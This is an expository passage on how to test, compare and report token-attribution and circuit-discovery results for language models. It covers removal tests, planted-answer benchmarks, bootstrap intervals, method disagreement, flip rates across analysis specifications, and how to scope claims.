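Soft versions of the two tests try to avoid the sharp cut between kept and removed tokens. Each token's score must lie between 0 and 1, and the test keeps the token with that probability, setting its embedding to zero otherwise. Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities on the original text and on the thinned text, $D_{\text{remove}}$ the same distance when the test uses the opposite probabilities, and $D_{\text{blank}}$ the distance when everything is zero. Then

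$$\text{Soft-NS} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D_{\text{keep}}}{D_{\text{blank}}}\right), \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_{\text{blank}}}.$$

Soft-NS corresponds to sufficiency and Soft-NC to comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan noticed in January 2026 that these tests reward large scores. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The order is the same, but the second method keeps 1.6 tokens on average and the first only 1.1, so the second will usually do better on Soft-NS. The same thing happened with Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews:

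| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT (a relative of gradient methods) | 20 | 0.087 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing (blanks out each token inside the model) | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second because they kept the most text. π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC correct for this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the words. In the small example, $\alpha = 0.5$ turns 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 into 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the two methods then tie, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and average the results.

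The ranking on the film reviews nearly reversed between Soft-NS and π-Soft-NS. Attention and Value Zeroing moved from the bottom two places to the top two, and random scores fell to last. When scores were averaged over five datasets, no method was clearly best on π-Soft-NS for both Llama and Mistral-7B, but Grad-ELLM came first on π-Soft-NC for both.

That win deserves some caution because Huang and Chan designed both the method and the metric. For each dataset, they also tried several values for the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines and kept the one that did best on these same metrics. Random scores still beat at least two established methods on average π-Soft-NC for each model. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the words. Huang and Chan say it is unclear whether the model needs that much context or the methods put their top tokens in the wrong order.

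Even when the amount of text is equalised, the input isn't normal text, because the test feeds the model zeros in place of words. The tester must also decide whether to let the model redirect its attention when words disappear. As in the experiments on attention sinks, freezing the attention weights tests only a token's content, while letting them change tests the whole token. Huang and Chan ran the tests both ways, and Grad-ELLM no longer had the best average on π-Soft-NC for Llama when they froze the weights from the original text.

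### Planting the answer

Removal tests have another weakness with large models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model may ignore the prompt and answer from what it learned in training. If a passage says that Paris is the capital of France, removing the passage hardly changes the answer. Good and bad methods then all get a comprehensiveness near 0, so the test can't show which to trust.

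A better test uses a question where the researcher knows what the model relied on. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) does this with false statements. One passage says that Newport County, a Welsh football club, has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, and one that answers "Newport" used its memory. Other prompts contain a passage about an unrelated organisation, or two passages with different wrong answers, in which case the researcher can tell from the answer which passage the model used.

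Sun and colleagues tested four methods on four datasets and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models. The three established methods were feature ablation (leave-one-out with padding in place of the removed token), Integrated Gradients, and attention from one head in the last layer. The fourth, MechLight, is their own. It looks for the head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer and highlights the tokens that head attends to.

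The first test was whether the five highest scores in a passage show if the model used it. With one false passage, feature ablation removed about 20% of the uncertainty in a typical case, MechLight about 17%, and Integrated Gradients and attention about 9%. With two passages, MechLight removed only about 25% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, and feature ablation 18%.

Integrated Gradients did much better at finding the answer inside a passage the model had used. The score is the average of 1 divided by the answer token's rank, so 1 means the token always came first and 0.1 corresponds to tenth place. With one false passage, MechLight scored 0.345, Integrated Gradients 0.310, feature ablation 0.175 and attention 0.147. A highlight on "Ankara" may therefore be in the right place if the model used the passage, but a highlight from Integrated Gradients is poor evidence that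 the model used it.

All four methods did worse on long passages, and with two long passages their errors depended on position. Feature ablation and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the later passage, while the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not change this pattern. In 200 cases where the five highest-scoring tokens did not include the copied answer, the methods often highlighted punctuation, words next to the answer, or question words such as "who".

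Sun and colleagues were surprised that Integrated Gradients and attention did so badly, because both had scored well on removal tests. But the two kinds of test sometimes agree. Feature ablation is often among the best methods on removal tests, and it did fairly well here too.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. MechLight requires the rival answer, which a user seldom knows, and Integrated Gradients used only 10 steps, which may have hurt its accuracy. The framework also covers only short answers with one main source, since a summary that blends several passages has no single right answer to plant.

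Known-answer tests can also use models that should have learned nothing from particular words or positions, like those in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. If a method consistently favours some words or positions in these models, the bias comes from the method. But the paper predicts that removal tests will work poorly on such models, since there is no strong signal to detect.

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

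A researcher can keep the text readable by replacing a word with another that fits. ReAGent, one of the methods Huang and Chan compared, uses a second language model to suggest replacements. Even at reduced settings, it took 17.5 seconds to score a film review with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.3 seconds for attention. Only random scores had a worse average π-Soft-NS. The test's design may partly explain this, because it blanks words out, while ReAGent measures the effect of replacing them.

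Replacing a word with a close alternative, as with "Sally" and "Sarah", tests only whether the model tells the two words apart. *From Plausible to Actionable* also warns that synthetic text can contain patterns that a model exploits. For example, language models tend to prefer their own writing, so having a model rewrite a passage may change the output for reasons unrelated to the word being tested.

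### Randomising the weights

Researchers can also test the scores by replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers and computing the scores again for the same text. If the new scores rank the tokens in much the same order as the original ones, the scores must come mainly from the text or the model's design, not from what the model learned. For example, the method might always favour rare words or the last few tokens. Randomising one layer at a time is best because it also shows which layers affect the scores.

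The check can only rule a score out. Scores that change completely may still be wrong about both models.

A similar control has raised doubts about sparse autoencoders, on which QK attribution depends. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite recent work in which random versions of these autoencoders matched fully trained ones on two common tests. The researchers randomised the autoencoders rather than the language model, but here too a good score means little until we know what an untrained version would get.

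### Models trained to have words removed

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs try to fix the problem in training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to recover tokens that have been replaced with a special mask token. The share of tokens replaced varies from none to all. Masking a word is a fair way to remove it because the model has seen masked text throughout its training.

They say that a faithful score must meet two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means the score predicts the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance. Validity means training has prepared the model for that kind of change. Ordinary removal tests check agreement but don't ensure validity. Madsen and others had earlier achieved validity by fine-tuning existing models on masked text, but the resulting scores describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

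Steerling-8B also routes much of its computation through concepts with human-readable labels. Guide Labs trained it on about 1.35 trillion tokens and reports that it scores on average within roughly 10% of similar-sized open models on benchmarks, though those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This suggests that the design reduces ability moderately at this size, but the comparison comes from the developer, and today's strongest models are far larger than 8 billion parameters.

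Training a model with masks makes masked prompts familiar to it, but doesn't solve the problem of repeated information. If the prompt names Sally twice, masking one mention should still change almost nothing. To a model trained this way, a mask also means that a word is missing and that the context may reveal it. The effect of masking a word is therefore probably closer to what the word adds to its context than to the effect of deleting it. Training with masks also doesn't help explain a model that was trained in the usual way.

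### Making the change and measuring the result

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues prove a theorem that rules out any guarantee for scores such as Integrated Gradients. They therefore recommend a simpler way to test whether a particular change to the input affects the output, which is to make that change many times and observe the results.

They prove how well this works for a model with numerical inputs whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input. The user wants to know whether moving one input by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$. The procedure tries $n$ random values in that range and reports an effect if it sees one. It never raises a false alarm when the output is flat, and it detects a real effect with probability at least

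$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five tries are enough for a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. For ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a chance above 90%.

In their own experiments, testing the network directly often took less computation than calculating attribution scores. They tested what the network did by running 20 altered copies for each input, or about 200 runs for an example with ten inputs. Their SHAP settings for the same tables required up to 50,000 runs per example.

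No one knows a useful value of $L$ for a language model, and tokens don't change by small amounts. But the same idea works by sampling. If at least 1% of the possible replacements for a name would change the decision, 300 random replacements will catch at least one of them with a probability of 95%. For an auditor who wants to know whether applicants' names affect a hiring recommendation, the procedure could be:

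1. Fix the change and the outcome beforehand, for example replacing the name with another from the pool of real applicants and recording whether the recommendation changes.
2. Draw a random sample of real applications.
3. Run each application with its own name and with a replacement, keeping everything else the same.
4. If the model chooses its replies partly at random, run each application a second time with its own name, to see how often the recommendation changes by itself.
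5. Report the share that changed, in which direction, and the margin of error.

Suppose the recommendation changes for 80 of 1,000 applications when the name is changed, and for 50 when the same applications are run again unchanged. The 8% rate has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points either way, but only the 3 points above the 5% background rate are evidence that the name matters. The test requires 3,000 runs and no access to the model's internals. A model that always gives the same reply to the same input would need only 2,000 runs, because there would be no need to repeat the unchanged applications.

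The answer applies to the names and applications in the sample, and another auditor might reasonably choose different ones. Replacing a name can also change several things at once, since a name may suggest gender, age and origin. To find out which of these matters, the auditor has to choose replacements that, as far as possible, differ from the original name in only one of them.

Once the auditor has measured the name's effect, its attribution score adds nothing to the answer. The same is true for an editor who wants to know whether a paragraph can be cut, or a lawyer who wants to know whether one clause changed a summary. All three can specify the change they care about, so they can test it.

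Scores are still useful when nobody knows what to test. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of tokens, and few researchers have the compute to test every pair with many replacements. They can use scores to choose a shortlist and then test it directly, preferably on prompts that weren't used to choose it. The tests should also include some tokens with low scores, because a low score doesn't rule out an effect.

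## Finding out whether another analysis would give another answer

A score can pass one researcher's tests, and an equally careful colleague may still reach a different conclusion. The score may be an estimate from random samples, so a second run gives a different number. The two researchers may also have used different attribution methods, or made different choices about the rest of the analysis, such as the wording of the prompts or the cut-off for calling a token important. More computation reduces only the variation from random sampling.

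### Sampling error

Sampled Shapley values depend on which orders the computer drew, and regression scores depend on which deletions it tried. The simplest check is to repeat the calculation with several random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random draws) and see how much the scores change. A bootstrap interval gives similar information without running the model again.

Suppose a long prompt names Aunt Sally twice, and a researcher estimates Shapley values by adding the tokens in 100 random orders. In each order, whichever mention is added first raises the probability of "Sally" by 0.8, and the other adds nothing. By chance, the first mention in the prompt comes before the second in 56 of the orders, so it scores 0.45 and the second scores 0.35, although the true value is 0.4 for both. To bootstrap these scores, the researcher draws 100 orders from the original 100, allowing repeats,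 and averages again. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the averages runs from about 0.37 to 0.53 for the first mention and from about 0.27 to 0.43 for the second.

To find out whether one mention really outranks the other, the researcher should bootstrap the difference between their scores. Here the difference is 0.10, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the order could easily be due to chance. Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap is less reliable because the scores are linked, and whenever one mention gains 0.8, the other gains nothing.

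Some methods involve no randomness but are still inaccurate. Integrated Gradients with too few steps gives the same wrong number every time, so repeating it shows no spread. Comparing the result with a run that uses many more steps can reveal the error.

For a claim about many prompts, the researcher should resample whole prompts, because tokens from the same prompt are not independent evidence. Each round should repeat the entire analysis, including any step that picks out the top tokens. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that researchers say produce a behaviour. They made 100 bootstrap versions of each dataset, used each version to search for a circuit, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share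 divided by the number that appear in either.

The index averaged 0.56 across three small models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 connections each would score 0.56 if they shared 72. The circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have to share about 89 to score that high.

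Part of this spread comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With the fast gradient-based approximation that most researchers use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. When the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts would still estimate the mean to within about 10%. But a circuit either includes a connection or leaves it out, so a small change in a score near the cut-off can change the circuit. Lists of "the five most important tokens" have the same weakness.

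A better estimator can reduce the noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) improved a method that finds circuits with Integrated Gradients. They weighted each step's gradient according to how far the connection's value moved in that step. Circuits from different samples of the same data then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

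Rewording the prompts can change which circuit an analysis finds. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small would choose a singular or a plural verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Adding more prompts would not remove this difference, and an average over both groups might describe neither. Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing much less disruptive, with a Jaccard index of 0.80, but they did not paraphrase prompts for the verb task. It is therefore safer to compute scores and intervals separately for each template before combining them.

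### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the second kind of spread in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one said that the sizes of scores from different methods are not comparable.

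Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, which also work for tokens. Suppose method A ranks the tokens "Sally", "Aunt", "sad" and "visiting", in that order, and gives only "visiting" a negative score. Method B ranks "Sally", "sad", "Aunt" and "loved", and gives only "Aunt" a negative score.

| Measure | What it counts | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top four that both methods include | 3/4 |
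| Rank agreement | The same, but in the same position | 1/4 |
| Sign agreement | The same, but with the same sign | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same position and same sign | 1/4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order, for chosen tokens (here the three that both include) | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient for the same chosen tokens | 0.5 |

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), on four datasets. For text, they used a recurrent network that sorted news sentences by topic. They compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

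That is a low number, but the measure is strict. If one method puts an extra word at the top and otherwise keeps the other's order, every position shifts by one and rank agreement is 0, even though the lists share 10 of their 11 words. Two random rankings of 44 words would have a rank agreement of about 0.02 and a feature agreement of 0.25. The plain gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61, well above chance.

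The units being scored probably also affect how closely methods agree. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions of images, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. But the methods differed as well as the units, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the units.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

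Sarpong and Commey propose a better procedure, which starts from the possibility that the methods are measuring different things:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. The logit of "Sally" and its probability are different outputs, and words and tokens are different units.
2. Check that they use the same baseline and the same value function, meaning the same way of representing an absent token.
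3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses many more samples or steps.
4. Only if all of this matches, report that the methods disagree.

Most reported disagreements would not get past the second step. For example, KernelSHAP needs a baseline and a plain gradient has none, so there was no reason to expect the same ranking from both.

The procedure misses differences in which combinations of tokens the methods try. On the prompt that names Sally twice, leave-one-out gives each mention 0 and Shapley values give each 0.4. Both methods score the probability of "Sally", treat each mention as a unit and delete absent mentions, and both results are exact, so under the four steps this counts as a real disagreement. Sarpong and Commey include such differences in the general principle behind their procedure, so it makes sense to add them to the second step.

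Their principle also goes a little too far in saying that disagreement caused by different choices reflects only those choices. If a model's output were a plain sum of separate effects, leave-one-out and Shapley values would always agree. The gap between 0 and 0.4 therefore means that the two mentions interact, and anyone who knows how the methods work can use it to find duplicated information.

### What averaging achieves

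Averaging helps when the scores are noisy estimates of the same quantity. For example, averaging four independent runs of a Shapley estimator, each with 100 orders, gives half the random error of one run. Averaging the results of two different methods can help for the same reason, if both estimate the same Shapley values.

Averaging scores that measure different quantities gives a number with no clear meaning, as with leave-one-out and Shapley values on the repeated name. If one method's scores run from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1, the first largely determines the average unless the researcher converts the scores to ranks. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the methods share. Several gradient methods may all miss a token because the output has levelled off, and adding more of them would only make the wrong answer look better supported.

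Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that the explanations are right, partly because a developer can train a network to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement as something to control in training, so that a network learns to make accurate predictions on which the methods also agree. This may be convenient for users, but such agreement shows only that the training worked.

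A blend of ranks can still help researchers choose which tokens to test, but it is a new score and needs the same tests as any other.

### Counting how often the conclusion changes

Two people who use the same method can still choose different baselines, metrics, thresholds, prompts and so on. A full set of these choices is called a specification. Psychologists and economists have dealt with this problem by running every reasonable specification and reporting all the results, an approach called multiverse analysis.

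Two numbers summarise the results. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications chosen at random lead to different conclusions. If $N$ specifications give a conclusion, and $n_c$ of them give conclusion $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The largest share is the fraction of specifications that give the commonest conclusion.

Suppose we run ten analyses to find which token mattered most. The top token is "Sally" in six, "Aunt" in three and "sad" in one. Of the 45 pairs of analyses, 15 match on "Sally" and 3 match on "Aunt". The other 27 differ, so the flip rate is 27/45, or 0.6. The largest share, six out of ten, is also 0.6, but this is a coincidence. If the other four analyses had each given a different token, the largest share would still be 0.6, but the flip rate would rise to 0.67.

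The number of possible conclusions limits the flip rate. With two possible conclusions and many analyses, the rate can't go much above 0.5, so 0.4 would be close to the worst case.

### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used these measures to examine whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would produce compatible filings under the EU's AI Act if they based them on circuits. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documents that describe, among other things, the system's general logic.

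Mahale tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John task that Franco and colleagues used for ACC++. Each specification combined a way of scoring the model's 32,491 connections, a way of removing connections, the altered prompts that supplied replacement values, a metric, a threshold, a prompt wording and a random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers contributed most (early, middle or late) and how many components were involved. Mahale published the plan and the pass marks before running the main study, and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible results.

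One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced nine different statements about the same model, and 73.2% of pairs of specifications disagreed. The most common statement, that many components were involved and mostly in early layers, came from only 41.1% of these specifications. Another 28.5% produced the statement that a few components were involved and mostly in late layers.

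Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such evidence is good enough to file. The provider declares the range of defensible specifications, runs them all, and files a claim only if the share that supports it is at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a tolerance fixed in advance. With a tolerance of 20%, four-fifths of the specifications must agree. The GPT-2 statement failed at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. Vaguer statements also failed, including one with only two possible versions, the more common of which held in 73% of specifications. The rule is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which specification is correct, but someone still has to decide which ones are defensible.

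Fixing one choice at a time did little to stabilise the result:

| What stays fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Source of replacement values | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Scoring method | 70.2% |
| Way of removing connections | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Size of the circuit | 27.5% |

A choice can affect the answer even if fixing it only slightly reduces the number of flips. When seven choices vary together, the other six may cause nearly as many flips on their own. To measure the effect of the sample of prompts alone, a researcher would have to vary it while holding everything else constant.

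Circuit size made the greatest difference, but it results from the analyst's other choices and also appears in the statement. When Mahale removed it from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate was still 27.1%, above the pass mark of 20%.

That comparison is also the best evidence in favour of circuits. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27% for the discovered ones and 42% for circuits made of random connections, so the discovered circuits do contain information. Both figures are averages, and the rates vary a lot with circuit size. Nearly nine-tenths of the pairs behind the 27% come from the smallest size, 10 connections, where 45% of pairs disagreed, and the largest, 10,000 connections, where none did. From 500 to 2,000 connections, random circuits flipped less often than discovered ones. This matters less than it seems to, because a large random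 circuit touches nearly every component and so nearly always leads to the same statement.

The 73% gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas many analysts would probably keep the software's defaults, so it doesn't estimate how often two real analysts would disagree. The surviving specifications are also unbalanced. Just over half used comprehensiveness, because it lost almost none of its specifications while sufficiency lost 78%. The study's four metrics measure different things, so some of the flips come from analysts answering different questions. By Sarpong and Commey's standard, the fairer figure is the 59.4% with the metric fixed, which is still high.

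The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has published a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M, a model with a different design, using 924 circuit searches instead of 1,540, but had not run the repeat when the paper came out in August 2026. Larger models have more components to spread the computation over, which could raise or lower the flip rate.

### Applying the same measures to token scores

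For token scores, the researcher first needs a kind of conclusion that can be compared across analyses, such as "the highest-scoring token is 'Sally'" or "the applicant's name is among the top five". The researcher should fix the rule for turning scores into conclusions before seeing the results, so that nobody adjusts the wording afterwards. The rule can also use the bootstrap, for example by recording a tie when the interval for the difference between the top two scores includes 0.

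The next step is to list the choices that a competent colleague might make differently. For example, a researcher might run Integrated Gradients with three baselines (padding, another name and an average over many names), two outputs (the logit and the log-probability of the answer), two step counts and two wordings of the prompt, for a total of 24 analyses. If 20 of them rank "Sally" first, three rank "Aunt" first and one ranks "loved" first, the largest share is 20/24, or 0.83, and the flip rate is 83/276, or 0.30. The conclusion would pass Mahale's rule at a tolerance of 20% but not at 10%.

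It helps to check what the four analyses that didn't give "Sally" have in common. If all four used padding as the baseline, then every analysis with either of the other two baselines gave "Sally", but only four of the eight with padding did. A flip rate averaged over the three baselines, 0.23, would hide this difference. The researcher then has to decide whether to include padding. An auditor who wants to know how one name compares with another has reason to leave it out, because a padding baseline doesn't make that comparison. The decision has to rest on the question being asked, since dropping padding because its results differ would be the kind of flexibility that the exercise is meant to expose.

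Both measures can look better than they should. A claim as vague as "something in the first sentence mattered" may hold in every analysis, and a list with 50 step counts and one baseline will look stable because nothing important varies. Differences between step counts can also come from simple inaccuracy. If the answer changes between 20 and 300 steps, the list should exclude the 20-step analyses, since no one would defend them as an equally good way to measure the same thing.

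The number of combinations multiplies with each added choice, and a researcher may not have the compute to run them all. A random sample of combinations gives an unbiased estimate of the flip rate. Varying one choice at a time from a standard setting takes even less computation and shows more directly which choice matters. However, it misses effects that appear only when two choices change together.

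### Could several answers be right?

A model may contain several mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, and different analyses may each find a real one, so a high flip rate does not necessarily mean that the analysis failed. Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable if even unlimited data could not distinguish it from the alternatives.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in 536 ways. When they enlarged the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations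 grew from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, up to about four, presumably because it had less spare capacity.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may be satisfied with any explanation that works. An auditor who has to say where a decision came from would have more trouble with 85 explanations.

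Researchers can't search a language model exhaustively, but they can look for competing explanations. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a second circuit on the Mary-and-John task while penalising any overlap with the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two combined. Each solved the task perfectly with every connection outside it set to zero.

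It is less clear that the intact model uses both circuits. With the first circuit removed, the model got only 46% of the answers right, though it still contained more than nine-tenths of the second. The search selects connections because they work well in isolation, and some may contribute little when the rest of the model is running.

Two circuits with different connections may also perform the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copying task, in which a model that has seen "A B C D" and later "A B C" should continue with "D". The study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using groups of tokens that ranged from rare to common. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, as if the model had specialised. In all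 but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Such a result could mean that the tests are not sensitive enough to detect real differences. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same tests found a difference in these models. The tests could still have missed specialisation at particular token positions, or among features inside a component. For everyday work, the researchers suggest repeating the extraction and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

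Mahale reaches the opposite conclusion about the GPT-2 circuits. If the circuits were versions of one mechanism, they would get the same sentences right and wrong. Two of them agreed on 60% of sentences, but circuits with their accuracy would agree nearly that often by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing between two names, so they hardly explain the behaviour. The most accurate ones were right 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of sentences. Their kappa was still below 0.05, but only because their few mistakes fell on different sentences. Mahale also changed the extraction method and nearly everything else, whereas Makou and colleagues kept one method and changed the tokens. A reasonable reading of both studies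 is that repeated runs of one method often find interchangeable circuits, and that changing the method can produce circuits that differ in what they do, some of which barely work.

The number of alternatives may also depend on how sure the model is of its answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they have when the model is asked who the main character is. The model then preferred "Simba". This kind of switch worked for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, and never with 12 random neurons.

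A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it had a larger one. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, and the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the pattern needs confirming. The pattern makes sense, though, because when the model only slightly prefers an answer, many different small changes can switch it, and none of them has to be the only cause.

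In another experiment by Yavuz, a group of neurons seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their values with those from a question about a different capital changed almost nothing, so there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city. Different analyses could all identify these neurons and be wrong in the same way about what they do, so a low flip rate would not reveal the mistake.

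When analyses disagree about which token matters most, deletion tests make it fairly easy to tell several right answers from a wrong one. Suppose 20 analyses of the prompt that names Sally twice split evenly over which mention matters most. Agreement is poor, with a largest share of 0.5 and a flip rate of 0.53. But deletion tests show that either mention is enough by itself, so both groups of analyses have found interchangeable sources of the same information. All 20 agree if the conclusion is about the name rather than a particular mention. If half of them had chosen "bread" instead, those ten would have been wrong, because deleting "bread" would have changed nothing, whether or not the name was still there.

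## Drawing a conclusion and reporting it

The same attribution results can support one conclusion but not a slightly stronger one. "This score ranks 'Sally' first" only describes a calculation. "Removing 'Sally' changes the output" is a stronger claim because it describes how the model behaves, and a claim about why a head attended to "Sally" needs more evidence still.

### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

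To claim that a score ranks a token first, a researcher needs only a correct calculation that others can repeat. The researcher must state the method and its settings, and compare the result with a run that uses more steps or samples. If the score is estimated by random sampling, the token's lead over the second-ranked token must also be larger than chance would produce.

The most common mistake is to read the score as a cause. Sarpong and Commey list three versions of this mistake from published papers: that an input caused the prediction, that raising the input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that one input matters more than another to the real outcome the model predicts. The curve that got a score of −0.6 while its output was rising contradicts the second claim. The third would be unjustified even if the score described the model perfectly. For example,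 a lender's model might rely on postcodes even though moving house wouldn't make anyone more likely to repay.

To claim that removing a token changes the output, a researcher has to compare the output with and without it, and add a control. If the model's output is partly random, the control is a second run of the unchanged prompt. If removing the token breaks the sentence, the researcher should also remove other tokens of the same kind. The researcher can then make a causal claim about the model, limited to the prompts tested.

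A change of zero doesn't prove that the token has no effect, though it is often treated as proof. Another token may supply the same information, or two effects may cancel out. Anyone who wants to claim that a token doesn't matter has to remove it together with its likely substitutes, try more prompts, and say how large an effect the tests could have missed. If replacing the name changes the recommendation for none of 300 randomly chosen applications, it could still change as many as 1% of recommendations overall (with 95% confidence).

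To claim that a feature made a head attend to a token, a researcher should change the feature only where the head computes its attention scores, and check that the attention moves as predicted. Changing random directions by the same amount should have much less effect. The largest term in a QK attribution isn't enough evidence, because the same term may raise the scores of competing tokens equally. An effect on attention doesn't show that the feature affects the model's output, since other heads may compensate.

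The feature's label may also be too broad. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that a feature can seem to stand for a concept but fail to respond to some examples of it. One cause is absorption, where a more specific feature responds instead. For instance, a feature for first names might stay inactive on a famous person's name that has its own feature. The paper recommends checking recall, the share of the concept's examples that the feature responds to.

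The claim that a head follows a rule on all text is the hardest to support. The rule has to be precise enough for someone else to predict the head's attention from it. The researcher then has to test it on a random sample of ordinary text, including passages where the rule predicts no attention, and count the failures. Even a sample with no failures can't rule out rare ones, so the researcher can claim only that the head follows the rule on "nearly all text of this kind".

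People most often overstate this claim by generalising from the texts on which a head was most active. Lan and colleagues use the term "interpretability illusions" for explanations that look right but fail on broader data. Luger and colleagues would have produced one if they had stopped at saying that the line-width head in Haiku "attends between the two tokens of a year", because it does so strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

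### When the evidence falls short

Narrowing the claim takes no further computation. "The name has no effect on recommendations" can become "replacing the name changed none of the 300 warehouse job recommendations we tested with the March version of the model". The narrower claim is still useful to an employer hiring warehouse workers, but not to one hiring nurses.

If the reader wants to know the effect of a specific change, the researcher can make that change and observe the result instead of using the score. This is usually better than refining the score, but it requires access to the same version of the model, and someone investigating a decision from last year may have only the logs.

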